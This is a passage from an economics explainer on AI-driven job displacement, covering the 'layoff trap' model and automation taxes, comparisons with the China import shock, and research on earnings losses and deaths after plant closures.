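Foreseeing the outcome does not change what firms do, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would give up the savings from its own. Voluntary pacts fail for the same reason. If five of the ten firms agreed to act as one, they would cut back only to 52.5%, the other five would stay at 66.5%, and each member would gain by breaking the agreement.

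### Which policies change the firm's decision

An automation tax is a charge on replacing a worker with a machine, meant to make firms account for the costs they impose on others. In the example, the right charge is 0.315 of a wage, or $15,750 per automated task, equal to what a layoff costs the firm's rivals. Firms that pay it stop automating at 35% of tasks.

Whether owners gain from the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. At 35% automation, each firm would pay about $5.5 million a year. If the government refunded this to firms in equal lump sums, each would keep the full $3.1 million gain. Without the refund, each would be about $2.5 million worse off than with no automation, and would prefer the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, who would spend part of it on the firms' products. The claim that the tax makes everyone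 better off is therefore much easier to defend if firms get the money back.

A universal basic income does not change how much a firm automates, because it pays everyone the same amount whether or not they lose their job. It adds a constant sum to the industry's sales, and a firm deciding whether to automate one more task considers only what that task changes. A tax on profits does not change the decision either, because if the government takes, say, a fifth of every firm's profit, the level of automation that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

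Retraining narrows the gap by raising η, as do payments that go only to displaced workers, such as severance or wage insurance. If η rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example, the gap would shrink from 31.5 to 18 percentage points. Firms would automate slightly more, 68% instead of 66.5%, but the gap would shrink because each layoff did less damage. It would close only if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay.

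Giving workers a share of profits narrows the gap very little. Even if workers received all the profits, the gap would still be 28.6 points, because they spend only half of what they receive on the industry's products.

These results concern only the incentive to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a basic income would raise living standards, and that their analysis leaves out the administrative and political costs of every policy, including the tax.

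### Testing the assumptions

The simplest version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption. If owners spent half their profits on those products, firms would automate 63.6% of tasks and the joint optimum would stay at 35%. They also let wages fall as layoffs mount. A fall from $50,000 to $40,000 would reduce automation to 47%, but the joint optimum would fall too, to 22%. The gap between the two disappears only if wages drop to the cost of the AI, which would impoverish the workers.

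A harder objection to answer is that money leaving one industry can return in another. Owners who do not buy more of a mass-market product may buy holidays, build data centres or lend the money to someone who will spend it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich households already have enough mass-market goods and that firms cannot quickly switch to making luxuries. They discuss this in an appendix but do not include it in the main model, which has one industry and one period.

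The same appendix discusses central banks. When owners save more and workers spend less, interest rates normally fall, which encourages others to borrow the extra savings and spend them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this stops working when rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow because their losses are lasting. American rates did stay near zero for seven years after 2008, but they are usually higher. The argument about displaced workers is weaker, because companies, home buyers and governments can still borrow.

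The diagnosis also differs from that of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, who thinks AI might raise unemployment without leaving idle capacity. In the layoff trap, the problem is too little spending, and the natural remedy is lower interest rates. A central bank would need to know which of the two situations it faced.

The model's assumptions about output favour the tax. In the basic version, an industry produces the same quantity however many people it lays off, and weaker demand only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in dollars, so they count the lower price as a loss to firms but not as a gain to customers. They then let AI produce more than the worker it replaces. Firms automate even more, because each hopes to take sales from the others, but when they all automate, no firm's share grows. Here they concede that measuring in dollars understates what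 consumers gain. Even in this version, cheaper products never lead firms to hire again, though they could in the translation trade.

η therefore captures all of the economy's ability to absorb displaced workers. If displaced workers recover their full pay, the gap is zero. If they move to better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1 and firms automate too little, so the right policy is to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is below 1 because displaced workers have suffered large and persistent losses in the past. This is good evidence about those workers but weaker evidence about total spending, because it leaves out what everyone else does with the gains.

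*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) finds a related trap in a model that allows flexible wages and local ownership. Service firms in one region, such as law or design offices, can keep a team of specialists or replace part of it with AI that charges by use. Suppose a firm pays its full team $1 million and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees. After automating, it pays $0.7 million in wages and keeps 70 cents. If all the firms keep their teams and each sells $2 million, each earns $0.8 million, and a firm that automated alone would earn $0.7 million. If they all automate, local spending shrinks and each sells perhaps $1.3 million. Each then earns $0.21 million, and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn $0.17 million. In both situations, no firm gains by switching alone, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams.

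The two models therefore call for different policies. In the layoff trap, automation is always profitable, so a tax has to continue for as long as the problem does. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams is enough. It costs the public nothing and ends once the teams are back. Their trap is most plausible for a region that buys its AI from elsewhere, because the fees leave the local economy. A country that is home to the AI companies keeps more of the money.

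Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas never relax their assumption that the industry faces no foreign competition. They acknowledge that if only one country taxed automation, the tax could push automation abroad. They suggest international agreement, or border charges like those some governments apply to carbon. Such charges are simpler to apply to steel at a port than to a translation or contract review that arrives by email.

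The model has not yet been properly tested. Employers in the United States cited AI for roughly 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a current crisis. They suggest looking for falling profits in industries with mass layoffs as evidence, since technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits.

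### Other reasons to slow automation

The layoff trap needs competing firms and lost sales, but some economists think automation can go too fast without either. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that displaced workers take time to change occupation and can borrow little while they do. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $20,000 for three years and then recovers to $45,000. The worker would like to borrow against the later pay but cannot, so losing a dollar in those three years hurts far more than gaining a dollar afterwards helps. The firm ignores this when it decides how fast to automate.

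Beraja and Zorzi calculate that slowing automation raises welfare by 4%, even if the government has no preference for equality. Important gains remain when social insurance is already generous. They would tax automation only while workers are moving to new occupations, and not in the long run.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also favour temporary taxes on both technology and trade. When workers need time to adjust, a change spread over several years does less harm than the same change all at once. A slower change also gives workers less reason to move, and the paper's formulas allow for this as well as for existing income taxes and assistance programmes. Lehr and Restrepo applied the formulas to Chinese imports, to machines that replaced routine jobs, and to Colombia's opening to trade in 1990, which they concluded should have been more gradual.

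An older argument for taxing robots concerns fairness. It appears in João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles's *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) and in Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). Beraja and Zorzi point out that automation is efficient in these models, and that the government taxes robots in order to redistribute. Someone who cares only about total income would have no reason to support the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best tax falls to zero over time, as the displaced generation retires and younger workers choose occupations knowing what robots can do.

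Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask whether governments should steer firms toward developing technologies that make workers more productive. Steering is most valuable where safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering rises at first, but past a certain point it declines and redistribution becomes the better policy. This fits Korinek's earlier work with Suh. If machines can do every task, keeping wages up means giving up nearly all the output they could produce, while using the machines and sharing the proceeds sacrifices far less output.

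### What an automation tax would cost

In the example of ten firms, the tax stops each firm from automating 315 tasks. Automating them would have saved between $1,750 and $17,500 per task after integration costs, or about $3.0 million a year in total. The tax also preserves $5.5 million of spending per firm. If that spending would otherwise have vanished, the tax produces a net gain of $2.5 million a year per firm. If it would have reappeared elsewhere in the economy, the tax wastes $3.0 million a year per firm, because the sales it protects would not have been lost to the country as a whole.

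A tax on automation does least harm when the technology is barely better than the worker. If AI costs $48,000 to do a $50,000 job, preventing the switch costs society only $2,000 a year, while the worker may lose much more. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that in the United States, the last tasks firms automate add little to productivity but displace workers and push employment below the level that is best for society. They also found that cutting taxes on labour, which makes people cheaper to hire without penalising machines, would raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts between 2000 and 2018 did.

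A tax on automation can do serious damage when the technology is very productive. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a whole economy with flexible prices under two sets of assumptions. In a deliberately harsh case, automation makes skills harder to acquire and old equipment obsolete, and consumption falls by half. In the favourable case, higher productivity raises consumption by 18%, but the consumption of low-skilled people with little wealth falls by 17%, so they still need a transfer or a share in ownership. A tax that stopped automation in this case would eliminate the 18% gain and nearly 40% of the capital stock. Bayraktar places the current American economy near the boundary between the two cases, so the evidence does not yet show whether such a tax would help or hurt.

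The tax would also be hard to collect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that authorities could estimate automation from payroll records and purchases of AI. But a firm that never recruits a junior accountant has no dismissal to report. A new company that starts with AI and three employees has not replaced any of its own workers, although it may take business from one that employs 50. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI is intangible, mobile and built into many services, which makes it harder to tax than a physical robot. South Korea's "robot tax", often called the first, was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. Governments may still want to tax AI to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages, and some of the 2026 plans would regulate the pace of displacement directly.

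The rate is also hard to set in advance, because it depends on η. If displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, the right tax in the example is $15,750 per task. If they recover 90%, it is $2,250. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that even an imprecise tax would bring large gains, but this holds only if the tax is not far too high. With 90% recovery, untaxed firms would automate 69.5% of tasks, when the best level is 65%. Under the $15,750 tax they would automate 38%, an error six times as large as the one the tax was meant to correct.

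## The China import shock: places recovered, displaced workers did not

The right rate for an automation tax depends on how much of their lost pay displaced workers recover. Economists have studied this closely for American factory workers who faced competition from China. China's share of American spending on goods rose from 0.6% in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, and grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Far fewer of the workers who lost their jobs moved to growing industries or towns than most economists had expected. The places that imports hit hardest eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but most of the new jobs went to other people.

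### Separating imports from other causes

American factories were also automating in these years, so the national decline in factory work does not measure the jobs lost to imports. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) therefore compared 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. Zones with equally large factory workforces faced very different levels of import competition, depending on what they made. By 2007 China supplied more than 40% of American imports of toys, luggage and rubber footwear, so a town that made toys was far more exposed than one that made aircraft parts.

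The economists assigned each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports. For example, if American imports of Chinese furniture rise by $2 billion and a zone has 4% of the country's furniture workers, its share is $80 million. That is an exposure of $1,600 per worker if 50,000 people work in the zone, or $160 if 500,000 do. The zone's total exposure is the sum of these per-worker figures across all industries.

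Imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China, such as a housing boom that increases American demand for furniture. To exclude these, Autor, Dorn and Hanson predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales jump in all of these countries at once, the likely cause is that Chinese factories have become more productive or that trade barriers have fallen. The method would fail if demand had risen everywhere for a common reason, such as a worldwide housing boom. But the result hardly changed when the economists left out steel, flat glass and cement, which such a boom would affect most. They also found no consistent tendency for the same zones to lose factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, before the imports arrived.

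Each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. These imports grew by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.1 points, more than half of the actual decline. Autor and colleagues attributed only about half of the import growth to changes in China, so their estimate is lower, at 982,000 factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, after 548,000 in the 1990s. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, also counted losses at suppliers and at businesses whose customers had less to spend, and estimated a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

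Even 2.4 million jobs lost over 12 years averages only 200,000 a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 2.5 million workers displaced annually, by the latest official count. The American economy regularly absorbs losses of that size, but not when so many happen in a few towns.

### The dispute over the national total

Comparing zones measures relative job losses, so it cannot by itself establish how many jobs the country lost. If an exposed zone loses 1,000 factory jobs relative to another, it may have lost 1,000 while the other lost none, or it may have lost none while the other gained 1,000 because cheaper Chinese parts allowed firms there to expand. *You Autor Know* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, makes this its main objection to the national estimates. Autor, Dorn and Hanson accepted in 2013 that their total rested on an assumption, but thought it plausible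 because the United States was buying far more from China than it sold there.

AEI also lists studies that corrected details of the data or method and found smaller effects. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel's estimate was 55% smaller, which would reduce the 982,000 to roughly 440,000. Bloom and colleagues found effects 38 to 58% smaller when they used only the years with the best employer data. Other studies found gains that offset the losses. Wang and colleagues concluded that total employment rose in exposed zones, because cheaper computers and office equipment helped firms outside manufacturing. Feenstra, Ma and Xu estimated that exports to China offset much, and perhaps all, of the damage, though their results are imprecise. If China had stayed out of the market, Vietnam or another low-wage country might have taken some of these jobs.

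These criticisms cast doubt on the national total, which may be well below a million. They have less bearing on what happened to workers in the exposed factories, because new office jobs in another city do not restore a furniture maker's pay. To find out whether those workers recovered, economists had to follow them individually.

### Who got the new jobs

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did this for 2000 to 2019 in *Places versus people*. They used the earnings records that employers in 43 states file for unemployment insurance, linked to census and tax data. They estimated what happened in a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation (a typical amount) above average. The table applies their estimates to a zone that had 100,000 working-age people in 2000 and shows changes relative to a zone with average exposure.

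| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

By 2019 the zone had more than replaced its lost jobs, but a smaller share of its working-age people were employed because that population had grown faster than the number of jobs. For example, if 70,000 of 100,000 working-age people had jobs at the start, 72,100 of about 104,500 would have them at the end, and the employment rate would drop from 70% to 69%. The fall in the rate is statistically distinguishable from zero for 2010 but not for 2019.

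Moves by local factory workers accounted for only about 200 of the 3,500 new jobs. The largest share came from people who were under 18 in 2000. Many of the other jobs went to adults who had no recorded job in 2000, including immigrants who took their first American job in the zone. College graduates accounted for more than 95% of the net gain in jobs, and women for nearly three quarters. US-born white and Black workers without a degree bore almost all of the net losses.

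The new jobs also paid less. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs had been in the middle or top third of national earnings, but 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third. Hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants did most of the hiring. Autor and colleagues suggest that the ageing of the factory workforce helps explain this. When former factory workers retire, federal pensions and health insurance bring money into the area, and some of it pays for nurses and care staff.

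More than half of the long-run decline in factory jobs came from young people never entering factory work rather than from dismissals. American payroll records show a similar shortfall in hiring for AI-exposed jobs. In the import shock, many young people eventually found other work, but this took about ten years to show up in local employment.

### What happened to the original workers

Most people who worked in exposed factories in 2000 did not leave the workforce for good. In 2010, about 10 fewer per 1,000 of them were employed in the more exposed zone than in a zone with average exposure. By 2019 that gap had shrunk to about 3, but 25 more per 1,000 had moved into local jobs outside manufacturing, which usually paid less. Factory workers who started in the middle third of earnings became less likely to reach the top third, even when they stayed in manufacturing.

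The lowest-paid workers lost the most. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Washington think tank the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), summarises earlier research on individual earnings. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the most exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of their starting pay compared with similar workers elsewhere, or $30,000 for someone who began on $25,000 a year. Workers in the middle third lost much less, and the highest-paid third lost almost nothing, because they left for other firms early. Low-wage workers tended to stay until the mass layoff. These averages include people who kept their jobs throughout, so those who were laid off lost more.

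Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job in another zone, although economists had expected displaced workers to move away. In the example, about 400 to 600 fewer people left for work elsewhere in the first two years, and the number was still about 290 lower in 2019. Native-born white workers account for the decline. Autor and colleagues offer three possible reasons without choosing between them. Some people may have been unable to afford a move or unwilling to leave their families. Benefits and falling living costs may have made it easier to stay. The towns where a furniture worker might have found similar work were often losing their own factories.

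A government that tracked only the number of local jobs would have concluded by the late 2010s that these places no longer needed help. A programme that ended when local employment recovered would have cut off the displaced workers it was meant for, most of whom had not got the new jobs.

### Harm to families, neighbours and taxpayers

The losses also reached people who had never worked in a factory. When a plant closes, its workers spend less at local shops and its suppliers lose orders. Acemoglu and colleagues found larger losses when they measured whole local labour markets rather than industries, which fits this explanation. In the most exposed zones, jobs outside manufacturing replaced only about 60% of the lost factory jobs in the first decade.

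*Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2020) found a stronger version of the same effect in Germany. Regions where a large employer made mass layoffs lost many more jobs than the employer had cut, with the worst losses at firms in the same broad industry. But people who worked in the region at the time fared much better than the region did. Those under 50 lost no employment on average, because they moved to jobs elsewhere. Local job totals therefore overstated the harm to the original workers in these German regions, whereas in American factory towns they eventually hid it.

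Lower incomes also reduce house prices and the taxes that pay for local services. Feler and Senses found that American zones exposed to Chinese imports collected less revenue and provided fewer public services, which can make a town less attractive to new employers. Federal disability payments per person in exposed zones rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. Most people who start receiving disability benefits keep them until they retire or die, so a layoff that leads to a disability claim can cost the public far more than temporary help would have.

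Earlier work by Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition also reduced marriage and raised the share of children living in poverty and in single-parent households. Other studies linked it to more crime and deaths. But most of this evidence stops around 2007, and nobody has yet established whether children in the affected towns did worse as adults.

Researchers have linked exposure to Chinese imports with greater support for political extremes, especially on the right, in the United States and Europe. AEI doubts that job losses alone could explain a populist backlash. It uses the 2013 estimates to compare zones, each with 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 factory workers. By 2007, one of the most exposed zones would have about 2,700 fewer factory workers than one of the least exposed, or 14 for every 1,000 working-age people. It would have about 900 fewer than a typical zone,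 or about 4 to 5 for every 1,000.

The results for 2000 to 2019 suggest one way a modest loss of jobs could have a large political effect. Native-born white men without a degree became a steadily smaller share of the workforce in exposed zones, but they also moved away less often. Autor and colleagues think that seeing new people take new kinds of jobs around them may have shaped how these men judged trade.

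### Why AI could do less damage

The import shock was narrow. EIG calculates that 82% of American workers were in industries with no measurable exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. It counts about 5% of workers, roughly 6 million people, as highly exposed, and all of them worked in manufacturing. Most had no education beyond high school, and 6% had an advanced degree. By contrast, most workers who could do at least half of their tasks faster with AI have a bachelor's degree, and 18% have an advanced one. They are also better paid, and such workers found new jobs more easily in earlier shocks.

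Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across places. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average and unusually educated populations. This supports Gene Sperling's view that AI is unlikely to create another set of collapsed factory towns. EIG adds that interest rates apply to the whole country, so cutting them could do little for a few depressed towns but could help if AI reduced spending everywhere.

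David Autor, who helped to coin the term "China shock", also expects AI to be different. In Gardels's *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, he says that imports wiped out entire industries at once, while AI will mostly change how existing industries work. Chinese competition simply lowered the prices many American firms could charge. AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer people, so they are likely to survive and prosper even if some of their workers do not.

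### Why AI could do more

AI could affect many more workers than Chinese imports did. About 27% of workers are in occupations where AI could speed up at least half of the tasks, while 5% were highly exposed to Chinese imports. The 27% figure measures exposure, not job loss, and fewer than 1% of workers are in occupations where AI could speed up at least 90% of the tasks. But a firm can install software much faster than China could build factories and shipping routes. EIG considers a large, sudden loss of jobs unlikely because AI on that scale needs data centres that take years to build, and because rapid economic growth would create demand for other workers.

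Educated workers did well in past shocks, but they may not in a shock to educated work. Well-paid workers escaped the import shock because employers elsewhere still wanted their skills. An engineer at a failing toy company could design something else. If AI reduces demand for accountants in every city and industry at once, an accountant would gain little by moving. American factory workers may have stayed where they were for this reason, since the towns they might have moved to were also in trouble.

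The recovery of the factory towns also depended on young people and graduates, who took the new jobs in health care and teaching. In AI-exposed occupations, which often need a degree, employment of young people has already fallen, although many seem to have found other work. If AI spreads to that work too, young people and graduates will have fewer jobs to move into.

Interest rates may help less than EIG expects if Lisa Cook is right that AI could raise unemployment without leaving idle capacity. Job losses that are spread out are also harder to see. Autor told Gardels that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a "clerical shock", because "there is no clerical capital of America".

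### Gains for the country and losses for workers

Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He told investors that the China shock gave way to new industries and stronger businesses (Rogelberg, 2026, *The gains will be substantial*). National unemployment stayed low after 2001, and inflation-adjusted American manufacturing output grew by about 50% between 2001 and 2024. Slok expects AI to create more jobs than it removes. He cites radiology, where AI does part of the work and the number of practising radiologists has risen by about 10% in a decade.

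Autor and colleagues accept that free trade raises national output but dispute who gets the gains. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that average real income fell in a substantial share of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of what consumers saved on cheaper goods. Low national unemployment and rising output were compatible with these losses, so they would not be good evidence that workers displaced by AI had recovered.

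Germany and Switzerland lost fewer factory jobs to Chinese competition than the United States and Britain did, because they exported much more to China. In Japan, areas that specialised in industries where imports from China grew quickly gained jobs, helped by cheap parts and rising exports. Countries that sell AI, or sell what its users need, may likewise do better than those that only buy it. Banerjee and Wang's model predicts the same for regions.

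After the import shock, Hanson suggested raising unemployment benefits, or tax credits for low earners, in labour markets hit by a shock. This suits losses concentrated in a few towns, although some of the money would go to newcomers. If AI displaces 5,000 accountants across 300 cities, no city's employment figures will look unusual, so support would have to depend on each worker's job loss rather than location.

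## Plant closures, earnings and deaths

Support given to each worker after a job loss has to match the harm that loss does. Economists understand this harm best for people who had held a job for years and lost it when a large employer closed or made deep cuts. Their pay stayed well below its expected level for years, and the men among them died at higher rates than similar men who had kept their jobs. But death rates in the whole population usually fall in recessions, and anyone who says that job loss causes deaths has to explain that fall.

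### What a lost job costs in pay

In the early 1980s western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment, while the east of the state was doing much better. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used employers' pay reports to follow 5% of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. They selected workers who had been at the same firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce fell at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. Some may have quit or been fired for cause, but with cuts that deep, most probably lost their jobs for economic reasons.

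The table shows average annual pay, in 1987 dollars, for those who left in the last three months of 1981 and for workers who stayed with one employer through 1986.

| | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned less than the others, and the gap was fairly constant until a year or two before they left. Jacobson and colleagues assumed that it would have stayed constant without the layoffs, so they counted only the widening as a loss. By 1986 the gap had widened by about $5,200 a year, or 24% of what these workers had earned in the 1970s. Their pay had fallen by only $2,100, but that figure leaves out the raises they would otherwise have received.

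Among all workers displaced between 1980 and 1986, earnings losses five years later averaged about 25% of former pay, barely less than in the third year. Time out of work accounted for at most a quarter of the total loss. The rest came from lower pay in later jobs, which wage insurance is meant to cover.

Firms may lay off people whose pay was about to stagnate anyway. To allow for this, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), an earlier version of the work, let each worker's pay follow its own trend, and the estimated loss became slightly larger. People who left firms that were not shrinking, many of whom had probably quit, recovered within three to five years. The question is not fully settled. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, cites three newer studies that cast doubt on whether job loss itself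 causes large and lasting earnings losses.

Losses varied widely between industries. Five years later, workers from steel and other primary metals were losing 40% of their former pay, workers from professional, business and entertainment services 14%, and workers from finance, insurance and property only 3.5%. The finance result is encouraging because finance is the closest match to the office jobs exposed to AI. However, the figure comes from 183 people, and finance was growing quickly at the time.

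Workers also tend to lose more earnings when they are laid off during periods of high unemployment. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had been in their jobs for at least three years. They added up 20 years of lost earnings, giving less weight to later years. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of former pay. When unemployment was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000.

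One explanation, from *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, is that employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards in a recession, so displaced workers find it harder to return to jobs that use their skills. With unemployment now at 4.0%, the lower figure looks like the better guide. But the market for one occupation can be weak even when the national rate is low, so an accountant displaced by AI might face something closer to a recession.

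These estimates also affect the size of the automation tax. In the layoff trap example, the right tax was $15,750 per task if displaced workers recovered 30% of their lost pay. The Pennsylvania workers recovered about 75% within five years, which would lower the tax to about $5,600. But Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of displaced workers who never appeared in the state's pay records again. Some had moved away or become self-employed, and others had not found work. If all of them earned nothing, the average loss would be about 40% and the tax about $9,000.

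### Deaths among displaced men

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to Social Security records of deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006. The study covered 21,573 men who had held a steady job from 1974 to 1979, a third of whom then lost it in a mass layoff. It left out women because too few had such stable jobs in the 1970s. The table shows annual deaths per 1,000 men.

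| | Displaced | Not displaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 40% |
| 1994–99 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 15% |
| 2000–06 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 16% |

Sullivan and von Wachter estimated, after adjusting for age and former earnings, that displacement raised a man's risk of dying by 50 to 100% in the following year. The increase shrank over time but was still 10 to 15% after 20 years.

If 4 in 1,000 men of this age would normally die in a year, a doubled death rate means four extra deaths per 1,000. The smaller, lasting increase matters more for life expectancy. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so a man whose rate is 10 to 15% higher has about the same risk as a man 1 to 1.5 years older. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life, assuming the increase lasts beyond the years they observed. If a whole life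 is valued at $5 million, the loss of 1.5 years is worth about $100,000, on top of about $200,000 in lost earnings.

Men displaced in their 30s and 40s lost the most years of life. Those displaced near retirement lost few, perhaps because they could soon draw on pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

The results could be misleading if firms had laid off their least healthy workers, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at firms that made mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect that comparison. About 30% of the workers at the shrinking firms lost their jobs in the layoffs, so they divided the difference in death rates by 0.3 and got a similar long-run effect. They acknowledge that Pennsylvania's severe recession may make their estimates too high for a typical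 displaced worker.

### Deaths in places that lost work

Death certificates don't show whether someone had worked at a plant that closed, so researchers who study later closures compare places. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compares 112 manufacturing counties in areas that had a car assembly plant in 1999. In 29 of the counties, a plant in the area closed between 2002 and 2009, while in the other 83 the area's plants stayed open through 2016. Both groups had about one opioid death per 100,000 working-age adults in 2001, and their death rates followed similar trends before the closures.

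After a closure, opioid deaths rose for five years relative to the comparison counties and then levelled off. By the fifth year there were 8.6 more deaths a year per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65 (confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6). The researchers call this an 85% increase, although 8.6 is about 72% of the 12 deaths per 100,000 they report for the comparison counties. The rise in counties with less manufacturing was much smaller and not statistically significant.

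Factory job losses from import competition had similar effects. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied counties exposed to Chinese imports after the United States made its low tariffs on China permanent. In the more exposed counties, suicides and related deaths rose, especially among white men, but fatal heart attacks fell.

Industrial robots are the closer precedent for AI. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compares areas where robots spread at different speeds between 1993 and 2007. Among people aged 45 to 54, there were eight more deaths per 100,000 men and four more per 100,000 women for each robot added per 1,000 workers, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A brief by the same researchers, *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, attributes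 about 12% of the rise in overdose deaths over the period to robots. Robots also led more people to apply for disability benefits, but most of the extra applicants did not qualify.

Germany adopted robots without disruptive job losses, according to research summarised in Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*. Employment there moved from manufacturing to services mainly because new workers started in services, rather than because factory workers switched. If AI cuts jobs mostly by reducing hiring, as American payroll data suggest, fewer people may suddenly lose a long-held job. The harm would fall instead on young people who never get one, and the Pennsylvania studies cannot show what happens to their health.

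### How job loss could lead to deaths

Lower income is the best-supported explanation for the higher death rate among displaced men. In the Pennsylvania records, a man who earned 10% less had a death rate about 5% higher. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15 to 20%, which would predict a death rate 7.5 to 10% higher, or 50 to 75% of the long-run increase. Less steady pay might explain another fifth of the increase. When Sullivan and von Wachter compared men whose earnings had changed by the same amount, displacement itself made little further difference to their death rates.

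Lower pay may not have caused the deaths, because a man who becomes depressed after a layoff may both earn less and die sooner. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore compared groups of workers who differed in age, industry and former employer. Groups with larger pay losses also had larger increases in deaths, but the link was 40 to 50% weaker than between individuals. Trials that give people cash test the effect of income more directly.

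Lost income builds up slowly, so it does not easily explain why the risk of death is highest just after a layoff. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest acute stress as an explanation, and note a similar rise in deaths among people who have just lost a spouse.

Fear of job loss also affects people who are not laid off. Davis and von Wachter found that workers' worries about their jobs and pay follow the labour market closely and rose greatly in the 2008–09 financial crisis. They consider this anxiety a significant harm of recessions. But Sullivan and von Wachter found no sign of higher death rates among Pennsylvania workers who kept their jobs at shrinking firms. Anxiety about AI may therefore make many people unhappy without shortening their lives, though the Pennsylvania workers faced a different threat.

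Many Americans lose their health insurance with their job. The Pennsylvania records have no information on insurance, so they cannot show how much this contributed to the deaths. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because researchers have also found extra deaths after job loss in Sweden, where everyone has public health care.

The drug supply probably has more effect on how displaced people die than on whether job loss harms them. Deaths rose among the Pennsylvania men in the 1980s, before the opioid epidemic. Venkataramani and colleagues compared counties in the same years, which removes the effect of nationwide changes in supply, but a local surge at the time of a closure could still distort their result. Their later brief on robots found larger increases in overdose deaths in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, the opposite of what we would expect if prescriptions were the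 main cause. Displaced workers today still face a more dangerous drug supply than steelworkers did in 1982. Accidental overdoses were the third leading cause of death among working-age Americans from 2018 to 2023, according to *Suicide and Drug Overdose Mortality Among Washington State Workers*.

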